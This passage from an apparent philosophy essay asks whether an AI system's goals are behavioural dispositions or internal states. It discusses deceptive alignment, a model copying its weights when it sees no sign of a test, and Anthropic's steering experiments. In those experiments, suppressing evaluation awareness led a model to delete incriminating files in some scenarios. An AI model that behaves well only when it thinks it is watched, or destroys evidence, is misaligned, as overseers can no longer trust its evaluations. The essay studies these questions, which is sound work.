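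Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on the company's testing of that language model, describes a way to make such weak tendencies visible. It uses logits, the scores a network gives to each possible next word before a formula turns them into probabilities. The method exaggerates the difference between a new model and an older one:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits).

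Suppose the new model gives some word a probability of 1%, the old model gives it 0.1%, and the relative probabilities of all the other words are the same in both models. With α = 1, the word's probability rises to about 9%. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 in this way, the amplified version sometimes wrote that a scenario was a test when the ordinary model had not. This is behavioural evidence because the calculation needs only the outputs of the two models, although it may look like a discovery about the model's hidden thoughts.

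Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The network produces this text in the same way as the answer, so the reasoning is also part of its profile, whether or not users see it. A model that writes "this is probably a test" has at least a disposition to write that sentence in that context. The sentence may not describe what led to the answer, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had no good method for deciding how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

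Counting activations as behaviour would change the argument much more. Anyone who read a network's activations would be observing its behaviour, so internal evidence would do more than predict unobserved behaviour. Premise 1 would become easier to accept, but only because it would rule out so little. A lookup table and a machine that calculates its answers would have different profiles even if they always gave the same answers. People who think that goals are internal states could then accept premise 1 without changing their minds about anything, so the argument is worth discussing only if behaviour is limited to outputs. Ryle's examples of silent behaviour are also things a person does, whereas a single activation is more like the firing of a neuron.

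Some dispositions are not dispositions to produce outputs. In *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI*, Coates describes the chess computer Deep Blue's disposition to make suitable moves as the result of an underlying structure of other dispositions, each a tendency to pass from one physical state to another. Someone who held that a goal is one of these inner dispositions would agree that goals are dispositions but reject premise 1.

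Steering changes a network's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to them. A steered network is temporarily a different system, so its outputs are evidence about the original only given some theory of how the two are related. Kasirzadeh and McGeer note that heat or chemical treatment changes the intrinsic properties of glass, and that its dispositions change with them. If we instead treated altered activations as one more circumstance the original network could be in, we would also have to call a steel bar fragile, because it would shatter if someone first replaced its atoms with those of a wine glass. However, if some ordinary prompt would have produced the same activations, the steered output also shows how the original network would respond to that prompt.

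Further training changes the weights, so later outputs belong to the profile of a new system. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis mentions that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Striking the joint afterwards tests how fragile the annealed glass is, not how fragile the joint was before. The original model is still disposed to become the retrained one under that training, and developers may learn something from how little training it takes. A long conversation changes only the input, so anything a model with fixed weights does at the end of one was already part of its profile.

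### Finks, masks and antidotes

A test can remove the disposition it is meant to detect, or create one that was absent. C. B. Martin showed this with an imaginary machine he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. The machine cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire, so the wire is live until it is touched, but no current would flow. In reverse, the machine would make a dead wire live at the moment of contact. So the simple conditional analysis is false. It holds that a thing is disposed to respond in some way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in that way if it underwent the stimulus. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish when tested, and they also call the lack of a disposition finkish if the test would create that disposition. Lewis points out that an ordinary device, a fast circuit-breaker,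 could serve as a fink.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, shows that the same problem arises for goals. Suppose a cat is crouching at a mousehole to catch a mouse, but its owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse. So the cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, even though catching one is its goal now.

An AI company could produce a finkish case without meaning to. Suppose its server passes every question about explosives to a second, more cautious model. The first model is disposed to answer such questions, but no test of the service would show this, because the server would switch models before the first could answer. A thief who copied the first model's weights would find the disposition intact. A test can also create the disposition it is meant to detect. If testers train a model on dangerous tasks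 to see how well it can do them, the training may have produced the tendency they find.

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so it cannot create or remove a disposition of the weights. But if goals belong to individual conversations, as Chalmers's account of quasi-agents suggests, a test that begins by telling the model to maximise profit at any cost may create the goal that the testers then observe.

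Alexander Bird described a different kind of failure, in which the disposition remains but something blocks its effects. A uranium pile above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent one by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium. Bird called such things antidotes, and other philosophers say that they mask the disposition. A filter that removes harmful answers before users see them masks the model's disposition to give them, so a tester who sees only the filtered answers is testing the filter as well as the model.

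Behaviour can also suggest a disposition or goal that is absent. Lewis imagines a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would end up broken if struck, because the noise would bring a man who hates styrofoam to tear it apart. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that tries to kill but systematically misses slightly, so it behaves exactly like a bird that aims to wound. A coding model that deletes log files because of a badly designed clean-up tool might appear to be covering its tracks.

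In Lewis's repaired version of the conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. His example is a fragile glass watched over by a sorcerer, who would cast a spell to toughen it the instant anything struck it. The glass would survive a blow, but it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, and Lewis holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. His analysis counts the glass as fragile because it would break when struck if it kept its present structure.

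The repair does not deal with masks, since the uranium keeps its structure and still does not react. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, proposes a further change to cover them, while Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judged that no conditional account dealt satisfactorily with every counterexample. Tugby objects to adding "provided nothing gets in the way", because nobody could list all the possible obstacles, and if an obstacle is whatever would prevent the result, the analysis becomes trivial. He suggests taking seriously the view that having a goal is a real property of a system that determines what the system would do, rather than consisting in facts about what it would do.

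These difficulties affect how we should define a dispositional profile. If a profile were simply a list of what would happen to a thing in its actual surroundings, the sorcerer's glass and a tough glass could have the same profile, because both would survive every blow. Examining their structure would still show which was fragile, so the profile would fail to screen off the structure, even though fragility is a clear example of a disposition.

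For a neural network, we can avoid this problem by holding the weights fixed and listing the probabilities the network itself would compute for every input. The cautious second model then makes no difference, and neither does the filter, which acts only after the network has produced its output.

Interference inside the network is harder to set aside. Lewis accepts that a glass could be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck, if one inner property would cause the breaking and another would remove the first before it could finish. Similarly, one part of a network might push it towards a harmful outcome while another part switched the first off on every input where it could have had an effect, so that the outputs were always harmless. A dispositionalist who considers only outputs has to say this network lacks the harmful goal. One who agrees with Lewis could say it has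 the goal finkishly, but would have to admit that the complete list of outputs leaves out a relevant disposition, which internal evidence could reveal. Lewis also discusses an opponent who would say the glass has only a single compound disposition, and if that is right, the network likewise has no second, hidden disposition.

### A model that recognises tests

A model may behave well only when it recognises signs of a test in its input. That condition is part of the model's profile, because the same weights produce good behaviour when the signs are present and bad behaviour when they are absent. The case can seem finkish, since testing appears to make the bad behaviour go away, but the test does not change the model.

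Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how likely the response is under the relevant conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide a range of conditions will produce the response. They give the example of a dog that reliably sits when its master tells it to but ignores everyone else. Someone who had seen the dog only with its master might wrongly conclude that it would sit for anybody. They would have generalised from an unrepresentative sample, but their mistake would not show that obedience is something other than a disposition. Similarly, a model's disposition to behave well can be strong in tests but not robust enough to extend to real use.

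A dispositionalist can describe a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. Suppose the model would copy its weights to another computer whenever it saw no sign of a test. That disposition is a reason to say it has the goal of escaping, and its good behaviour in tests fits the same goal, as in deceptive alignment. But the testers have no sample of its behaviour when it sees no sign of a test.

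Testers can learn how a network behaves outside tests, even though any situation they set up is a test, because the network responds only to its input. If they give it a real customer's request, word for word and with the same surrounding text, it will compute the same probabilities as it did for the customer. This is harder to do for the most worrying situations, such as an opportunity to destroy evidence unseen, because they are rare and testers have to construct convincing imitations of them.

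A model could also treat every input as a test. It would behave badly if it ever treated a situation as real, but no input could make it do so, and it would always behave well. Its outputs would therefore never reveal its harmful tendency, as with the network that has the internal off switch. Premise 1 gives no reason to ascribe a harmful goal to this model, but someone who altered its weights or activations might find out what it would do if it stopped treating inputs as tests.

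### The physical basis of a disposition

An expert can find out that a glass is fragile by examining its molecular structure, without breaking it. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that every disposition has a causal basis of this kind, a property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The conclusion of the argument from dispositionalism, that internal evidence only predicts unobserved behaviour, may seem to leave out the causal basis, because the expert has learned something about the glass as it is now.

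But the structure is evidence of fragility only because experts know that things with that structure tend to break. The example therefore illustrates step 3, since the expert uses the structure to predict the effect of a blow that may never come. It does, however, refute the stronger claim that evidence for a thing's dispositions must come from its own past behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is the same thing as its basis. D. M. Armstrong thought that the fragility of this glass is its molecular structure, so the person with the microscope is examining the fragility itself, while the person with the hammer has to infer it from its effects. Prior and her colleagues identified fragility with the property of having some suitable basis, which explains how things with very different structures can all be fragile. Lewis preferred their view if he had to choose, but wrote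 his own analysis to be compatible with either.

Someone who applied Armstrong's view to goals could accept premise 1 but hold that internal evidence is more direct. Investigators would still have to consider behaviour. A glass has many properties, and one of them counts as its fragility because it would cause the glass to break if struck. Likewise, investigators who found a structure in a network would have to show what it would lead the network to do before they could call it a goal.

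They would also have to find the right structure. A network's weights are the basis of all its dispositions, so having the weights is not enough to know which part produces which disposition. Kasirzadeh and McGeer make a similar point about a trained dog, whose disposition to sit on command presumably depends on some complex feature of its brain that nobody can yet describe in detail.

A disposition can also outlast its basis. Lewis describes a glass that would lose one basis for its fragility when struck but immediately gain another, and so would still break. Similarly, developers who disabled the mechanism behind a harmful goal might find that another had replaced it.

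### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this evaluation awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic already knew that the model rarely misbehaved when it wrote that it was being tested. To find out whether recognising a test also affected the model's behaviour when it didn't mention being tested, Anthropic tried suppressing the recognition inside the network.

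Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected of representing or supporting evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, which people or other models then label. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from comparing activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI being tested and one describing an AI talking with a user. The researchers then steered the model away from each vector in turn, at every position in the text.

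The main test used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model was a company's assistant and emails revealed that a compliance scan might uncover its misconduct. During a maintenance period, it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions in any scenario. When the researchers used steering vectors to suppress evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors. With most vectors, it stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. All 14 vectors reduced how often the model said that it was being tested.

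Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered it away from ten randomly chosen features. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but still took no misaligned actions. They tried suppressing evaluation awareness in two other sets of scenarios too, with smaller effects or none:

| Scenarios | How often the unsteered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
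|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for self-interested wrongdoing | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in ways that did not depend on recognising them.

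The comparison with random features makes the result much more convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error. They could not rule out that some vectors also carried information about ethical behaviour. When they suppressed one vector in the compliance scenario, the model deleted the files without the written reasoning that usually comes first. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might simply have made the model reason less well.

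Steering can also reveal a mechanism that has little to do with how a model normally behaves. The researchers therefore looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention tests, the activity of four of the features predicted whether the model would misbehave only slightly better than chance. So the features seem to have some influence on the model's normal behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

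The steered responses come from an altered network, so they are not a sample of Claude Sonnet 4.5's own behaviour. They are evidence that representations connected with recognising a test help cause its good behaviour in some scenarios. To predict from this what the unaltered model would do in a scenario it took to be real, we must assume that suppressing those representations puts the network into roughly the state that a convincing scenario would. Testers can test this assumption by checking the prediction in more realistic scenarios, which Anthropic recommended building. Used in this way, the experiment is another example of step 3.

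We can infer less about the model's goals from the experiment. If the model aimed to appear harmless to its testers, it would probably behave worse when it stopped recognising tests. But the same could happen if signs of a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, as Anthropic suggested. In a further experiment with longer conversations, the additional bad behaviour consisted of complying with harmful instructions and being easily led. The model did not start pursuing harmful aims unprompted, which is some evidence against a hidden harmful goal.

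Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with varying effects. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's 2026 finding of "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in that model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, steering the model to suppress its awareness of tests made it more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The steering had little effect on deception or power-seeking, and the steered model still behaved better than unsteered versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

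In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. If that is right, Claude Sonnet 5 differs from the imaginary model that takes every input for a test, because there are real requests that it does not represent as tests. Anthropic can then compare the model's responses to those requests with what the steering experiments predict.

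## Goals defined by internal states and their causal role

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is a state with a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries typically cause and that makes people wince, worry and want it to stop. Functionalism and dispositionalism both describe a goal by its causes and effects, but for a functionalist these include other internal states. Two systems could therefore give the same output to every input even though only one had a state with the right internal connections. So functionalism does not by itself support premise 1, the claim that to have a goal is to have certain behavioural dispositions.

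### Lewis's method of definition

Defining several internal states by their effects on one another looks circular. In the early 1970s, David Lewis explained how to do it without a circle. Suppose someone has a three-line theory of a delivery robot:

1. Camera images cause the robot's map.
2. The map and the robot's goal together cause a route.
3. The route causes the wheels to turn.

We already understand "camera images" and "wheels", but "map", "goal" and "route" are new terms. Lewis would replace the new terms with variables and define them together. The theory becomes the claim that there are states x, y and z such that images cause x, x and y together cause z, and z causes the wheels to turn. The robot's goal is whichever state has the causal role of y. Lewis compared this to a detective who describes what X, Y and Z did to each other and to a murdered man. If only three people fit the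 description, his listeners can identify them.

These lines define what it is for the robot to have a goal, but not which goal it has. A longer theory could add that y, combined with an accurate map, produces routes that end at the post room. That addition is close to Stalnaker's definition of desire, except that it describes one state inside the robot instead of the whole robot.

Suppose an engineer builds a second robot that contains only a table listing a wheel movement for every possible sequence of images. If she copies the movements from the first robot, the two will always drive the same way. But nothing in the second robot fills the place of y, so on this definition only the first robot has a goal. Someone who knew everything the robots would ever do could still learn about their goals by opening them.

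A functionalist can still derive premise 1 by adding that suitable behaviour is always enough for a system to have the corresponding states. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block quotes a claim of this kind from Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language, people could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block agrees that very different mechanisms can support the same mental state, but he denies that every mechanism with the right outputs does so.

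Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, give another reason to look beyond dispositions. Someone who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on what else she believes and wants. They compare defining a belief by the behaviour it leads to with defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by each means of transport. In their view, behaviour is evidence of a belief because the belief helps to cause the behaviour.

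This argument is less effective against dispositional theories of goals. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, one of Moore and Botterill's examples, has few typical effects beyond correct answers to questions about Napoleon. The actions that come from a goal, by contrast, tend towards the same outcome if the system's beliefs are true. A dispositionalist can also repeat that an observer has to assign beliefs and goals together. But it is still coherent to think of goals as causes of behaviour, as most functionalists do.

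### Common sense or scientific psychology

Functionalists also disagree about which theory should supply the causal roles. Lewis took them from common sense, such as the common knowledge that people who want coffee and think there is some in the kitchen tend to go there. Psychofunctionalists take them from scientific psychology, including discoveries that would surprise most people.

Both kinds of functionalism define goals partly by internal states, but much more of the internal detail matters under psychofunctionalism. On the common-sense version, a network has a goal if it has states that interact roughly as beliefs, desires and intentions do, and many kinds of machinery could have such states. A psychofunctionalist might also require that a goal state compete with other goals for attention, or that it become inactive once the system has achieved the outcome. Under the second requirement,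 if researchers found that a state in a network never became inactive, they would have evidence that it was not a goal, even if this made no difference to the network's outputs.

Psychofunctionalists risk excluding minds just because they are not human. Block imagines Martians who behave indistinguishably from humans, and with whom people trade films and academic articles. Psychologists then discover that the two species think by different methods. For example, one might reason directly with sentences of its ordinary language, while the other might first translate them into an artificial language with simpler rules of inference. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

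A psychofunctionalist who relied on experiments with people might similarly conclude that no neural network has goals, whatever it does. Researchers could avoid this by developing a separate psychology of networks, but they would have to decide which of the networks' states to call goals. They would probably decide by comparing those states with the role common sense gives to goals, which would leave them with something like Lewis's version.

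### Representing an outcome

Representationalists hold that a goal must also represent the outcome the system aims at. Goldstein and Levinstein associate this kind of theory with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. On this account, to believe something, a system needs an internal state that represents it and plays the right role. In the delivery robot, y might only be a switch that makes the route-planner favour one corridor, so a representationalist would ask whether y represents the post room. Philosophers have proposed tests such as whether the state carries information about the room, whether it affects what the robot does, and whether its structure matches the room's.

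A system can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. A network that represents administrators being unable to log in may be predicting a fault, writing a thriller or trying to lock them out. A probe that responded in all three cases would detect the representation without showing what the network was using it for. Philosophers often describe the difference by imagining a mind with a "belief box" and a "desire box", either of which can contain the same representation. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism, point out that the boxes stand for different relations to a representation and need not be places where the mind stores anything.

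A network could also have a goal without currently representing it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights hold its stored representations, while its activations contain those it is using to respond to a prompt. If researchers find no trace of a goal in the activations for one prompt, the goal may therefore just be inactive. Moore and Botterill discuss a similar distinction in people. Someone who cannot recall an old friend's name may still recognise it in a list, which suggests that the name is in memory but hard to access. If a representation affects only a few processes in rare circumstances, they think there may be no clear answer to whether the person has the belief. So representationalism will not always settle whether a model has a goal, even when researchers have found a relevant representation.

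Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists are in a better position than interpretationists to settle whether language models have beliefs and desires, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals. But they doubt that a representation can count as a belief or desire if it does not guide behaviour consistently from one prompt to the next. Some apparent goals, such as the tendency of Dennett's chess program to get its queen out early, may also have no separate representation.

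### Mechanistic definitions in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers define a system's goals by its internal mechanisms. In a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They worried that training, which is itself a search for weights that score well, might produce a network that ran its own search with a different objective from the one the developers used. They called the network's own objective its mesa-objective.

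"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes a system's mesa-objective, which the system internally searches for ways to achieve, from its behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to be optimising, judging only by what it does. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Similarly, a chess program that had memorised good moves might have winning as its behavioural objective but have no mesa-objective. On this view, even perfect knowledge of the behavioural objective would not show whether the system was searching internally.

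Under Richard Ngo's mechanistic definition, a policy has a goal to the extent that it represents features of its environment and internally plans to maximise them. The goal is final if the policy would pursue it even with its other goals held constant. If a model plans to keep a server running only so that it can finish a report, keeping the server running is not one of its final goals.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* combines these ideas. An agent is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if researchers can divide it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The essay also conjectures that agents that behave in a goal-directed way will have this division if their goals are complicated enough and their environments varied enough. If so, behaviour would be good evidence of mechanism in the cases people worry about most. But the essay leaves open how much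 a collection of rules of thumb could achieve without search.

A maze-solving program, for example, might rely on rules of thumb, or it might follow each path to its end and then back up to try another. The essay treats these as two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Adam Shimi objected in a comment that the two programs would behave the same way only in the mazes used for training or testing. If he is right, the example shows that behavioural tests can miss a difference in mechanism, but it doesn't show that the two programs have all the same dispositions to behave.

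Mechanistic definitions can also group together systems that pose very different risks. According to the essay, a far-sighted agent and a short-sighted one may differ internally only in the rate at which they discount future rewards. Developers would have good reason to care about that rate, even though it would not affect whether the agent counted as goal-directed under such a definition.

Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, has compared behavioural and mechanistic definitions more generally. One of his examples is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, the component makes the model more likely to predict B next. Researchers have defined induction heads both by this copying behaviour and by the particular computation that produces it. The two definitions do not always cover the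 same components, because some that copy in this way also follow many other rules of thumb. Chan says he often meets people who confuse the two definitions and so think that researchers understand how large models work internally better than they do. Someone who sees a model pursue an outcome and reports finding its "internal goal" would be making a similar mistake.

Chan thinks behavioural definitions are easier to apply and still work when people are confused about causes. People could identify fire by its heat and light even when their best theory was that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Behavioural definitions are also better when the behaviour itself is what matters. If an AI system seizes power, for example, that matters whatever mechanism led it to do so. A correct mechanistic definition, however, lets people predict more, including how a component will respond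 to unfamiliar inputs and what will happen if they remove it.

Either kind of definition still leaves open which particular goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a system that aims to win a tennis match from one that aims to win it in less than a certain number of minutes. If a program contained its objective as a readable formula, an engineer could check whether the formula included a time limit. Trained networks do not come with such a formula, so researchers have to work out what their internal states represent, and the evidence for one goal may fit the other equally well.

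### Block's lookup table

Block introduced his lookup-table machine as a counterexample to a behavioural definition of intelligence, under which a system is intelligent if it is disposed to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it. The imaginary machine stores a list of every possible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, in which one participant always replies sensibly. At each turn, it finds a conversation on the list that begins exactly like the one it is having and gives the next reply in it. The machine would pass any conversational test within that hour, but Block argues that it has no intelligence of its own.

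Nobody could build Block's machine. If a questioner had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each of 50 turns, the machine would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. His argument therefore depends on people's intuitions about a machine unlike any they will ever encounter, though this does not refute his claim, which is about what intelligence is.

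*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If this is right, the example gives a behaviourist no reason to add internal processes to the definition. The machine's behaviour differs from a person's in at least one obvious way, since the machine would have nothing to say after an hour. A longer list would postpone the difference, but any finite list must run out.

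Applying the example to goals requires the further assumption that what is true of thinking is also true of having goals. People might agree that a lookup table cannot think and still say that a table of excellent chess moves is trying to win, just as they say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm. Someone who denies that the chess table has any goal could attribute the apparent goal to the people who chose the moves. A dispositionalist can reply that the table has the disposition wherever it came from, just as a glass that was deliberately made fragile is still fragile.

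Ngo replies to Shimi that generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour but different cognition are too remote from experience to shape everyday concepts. This reply would also undermine Block's use of the lookup table. If people should ignore these cases, they need other reasons to include internal mechanisms in the concept or exclude them.

For simple tasks, it is easy to build two programs that behave identically but work differently. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, so a programmer can write one program that chooses its moves by searching through the rest of the game, and record all its choices in a table for a second program to use. On Hubinger's definition, only the program that searches is an optimiser. Most people who played against them would probably say that both were trying to win, and might see no reason to take it back on learning which one used the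 table. Ngo's claim was about generally intelligent systems, so the example does not refute it, but it suggests that people's ordinary way of talking about goals is closer to dispositionalism when the system is simple.

### AlphaGo with and without search

Ngo gave a more realistic example of different internal processes, the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It includes a value network, which estimates how good a position is for each player. The full program also searches through possible continuations of the game and chooses a move that does well in many of them. According to Ngo, the value network is still very good at Go without the search, but it would be inaccurate to describe it as searching through possible games. He thought it would be hard to tell from their moves alone that the network and the full program were doing different kinds of cognition.

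Suppose a position looks hopeless for one player, but that player can win by a long sequence of forced moves. A program that searches could find the win by following the sequence to the end, while a value network that had never seen a similar position might misjudge it. Someone who knew which program was playing could predict this difference before seeing either play such a position.

The example is good evidence that knowledge of internal processes helps people predict behaviour. But this also means that the two versions of AlphaGo have different dispositions. A dispositionalist can therefore accept everything Ngo says about them as an illustration of step 3, the claim that internal evidence only predicts unobserved behaviour.

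The two versions also probably have the same goal. Someone who learned that the search was switched off would expect AlphaGo to play worse, but would probably still say that it was trying to win. Internal evidence can show how a system pursues its goal without showing anything new about what that goal is.

The mechanistic definitions give a less straightforward answer. A value network only scores Go positions, so another program must compare the scores of the positions each legal move would lead to and choose the best move. That comparison is a search one move deep. Whether the system is an optimiser could then depend on whether researchers count that program as part of it. They face a similar choice when a separate program has a language model write several plans and selects one.

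### Mental states without the behaviour

In other examples, creatures have the right mental states but not the matching behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined super-spartans, who feel pain but suppress all the usual signs of it. In the extreme version that Block describes, they lack even the disposition to show pain. Block adds the opposite case of perfect pretenders, who have every disposition to behave as if they were in pain but feel none.

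Perfect pretenders are possible because different combinations of mental states can lead to the same behaviour. A person with ordinary preferences who is in pain may act like a person who is not in pain but has an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain. Block notes that this argument does not apply to intelligence, because a system would have to be intelligent to pretend perfectly that it was.

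Goals seem to be somewhere in between. An AI system that wanted only to seem helpful would normally stop helping when it was sure nobody would find out, so its dispositions would differ from those of a system that wanted to help. To match a helpful system in every circumstance, it would also have to believe somebody was always watching, like the imaginary model that takes every input for a test. A functionalist can say that what such a system wants depends on its internal states, even though its behaviour fits both wanting to help and wanting only to seem helpful.

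Putnam's example also assumes that pain is more than a pattern of behaviour. That is easy to accept because people know what pain feels like. It is harder to accept that a goal could make no difference to what its owner would do in any circumstances. Most suppressed desires would affect behaviour in some circumstances. For example, people who want to leave a dull party but stay out of politeness would leave if their hosts asked them to go home.

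Galen Strawson's weather watchers, who have thoughts and hopes about the weather but cannot act, are a more difficult case. A representationalist can say that a weather watcher hopes for sunshine because it represents sunshine, pays attention to breaks in the clouds and is disappointed when it rains. But this assumes that attention and disappointment are enough for hope, without any connection to action. A functionalist whose definition of desire includes a line about causing movement, like the third line of the robot theory, cannot agree, because nothing in the weather watchers satisfies that line.

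One reply is that the weather watchers would act if they had working limbs. Block considers a similar reply, in which behaviourists appeal to capacities instead of dispositions. Roughly, a disposition has the form "if the system receives input i, it gives output o", while a capacity has the form "if the system is in internal state s and receives input i, it gives output o". The internal state can include having working limbs, so a paralysed person may still have the capacity to pick up a glass. But a behaviourist who makes this reply has put internal states into the definition. It is also unclear which movements a weather watcher's hopes would cause, since its species has never had limbs.

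A dispositionalist can instead adopt a wide theory, which includes dispositions to feel, or deny that weather watchers have desires in the sense that matters for action. The wide theory fits the example better but requires giving up premise 1. Denying the desires is consistent with premise 1 and is more plausible for goals than for hopes. People can hope for sunshine without having it as a goal, because they can't affect the weather.

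Behaviour can also be hard to describe without mentioning its mental cause. Block observes that the same movements might be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. Someone who lists "concealing evidence" among a model's dispositions has already assumed something about its goals. A dispositionalist can avoid this by listing only the commands the model would issue, but then has to explain which patterns of commands amount to concealment.

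### Evidence from cognitive science

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on experiments with people to argue against dispositionalism. They argue that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychology's generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs show what those relations are. They focus on belief but expect other attitudes, such as desires, to fit the same kind of theory.

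Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss an experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those who had to pick out spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those who had to pick out cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions apply to the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of the sorters' thoughts. "Not a diamond and not a heart" contains two negations, which take extra time to process. They argue that a dispositionalist can report that one group is slower but cannot explain why.

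Their account also predicts differences in response time. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has never thought about whether there are fewer than 127, should take slightly longer to agree to the second claim because they have to infer it. In one experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 shown too briefly for them to notice consciously then made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that an unconscious process uses the "if … then" structure of the thought to draw the inference, and that a bare disposition would not have this structure.

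Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add an argument about causation. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise needs some event to set it off. If the dispositionalist replies that the physical basis of the disposition does the causing, they ask what that basis is. They think no single kind of brain state corresponds to a particular belief, so the best candidates are mental representations. In that case, they argue, the dispositionalist has in effect accepted representationalism.

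A dispositionalist can answer that the two groups of card sorters have different dispositions, since one is disposed to sort more slowly. The groups might also produce different piles if the experimenters added a card from a fifth suit. People looking for spades and clubs should leave it out, while people looking for anything except diamonds and hearts should pick it up. So the form in which a system represents its goal may be valuable evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar situation, but a dispositionalist already accepts evidence of this kind.

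All these experiments also use behaviour, such as response times and errors, as evidence of representations. This doesn't count against representationalism, because scientists often infer causes from their effects, but it means the experiments cannot show that two people with the same complete behaviour have different beliefs or goals. Researchers who study neural networks can examine internal states directly, although they still have to work out what those states represent.

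The main disagreement is over what follows when representations explain behaviour. A dispositionalist can say that representations explain why someone has a belief, just as molecular structure explains why a glass is fragile, but that the belief doesn't consist in those representations. Eric Schwitzgebel has even said he would let people identify a belief with an underlying state if the laws of nature guaranteed that the state and the dispositions always occurred together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that scientists should take a thing's nature to be whatever their best explanations of it refer to.

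People have followed that advice for some categories but not for others. Moore and Botterill mention albino tigers, which count as tigers despite their unusual colour because they share an underlying nature with other tigers. But people call glass, biscuits and old paper fragile without expecting them to share a structure. If networks with similar goals have similar mechanisms, researchers will have a good reason to define goals by those mechanisms, as biologists do with tigers. If networks pursue the same outcome through different mechanisms, goals will be more like fragility, and a dispositional definition will be more useful.

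## What complete knowledge of behaviour would leave undecided

If two networks would behave identically in every situation, a dispositionalist has to say that they have the same goals, but this doesn't settle which goals those are. Even if researchers knew a system's whole policy, that is, what it would do in every situation, they might find that several different goals fitted it equally well.

### Inferring a reward function from a policy

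In reinforcement learning, a training program starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with a policy and look for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The inferred reward function is a model of what the system aims at, and need not be one that anyone used to train it.

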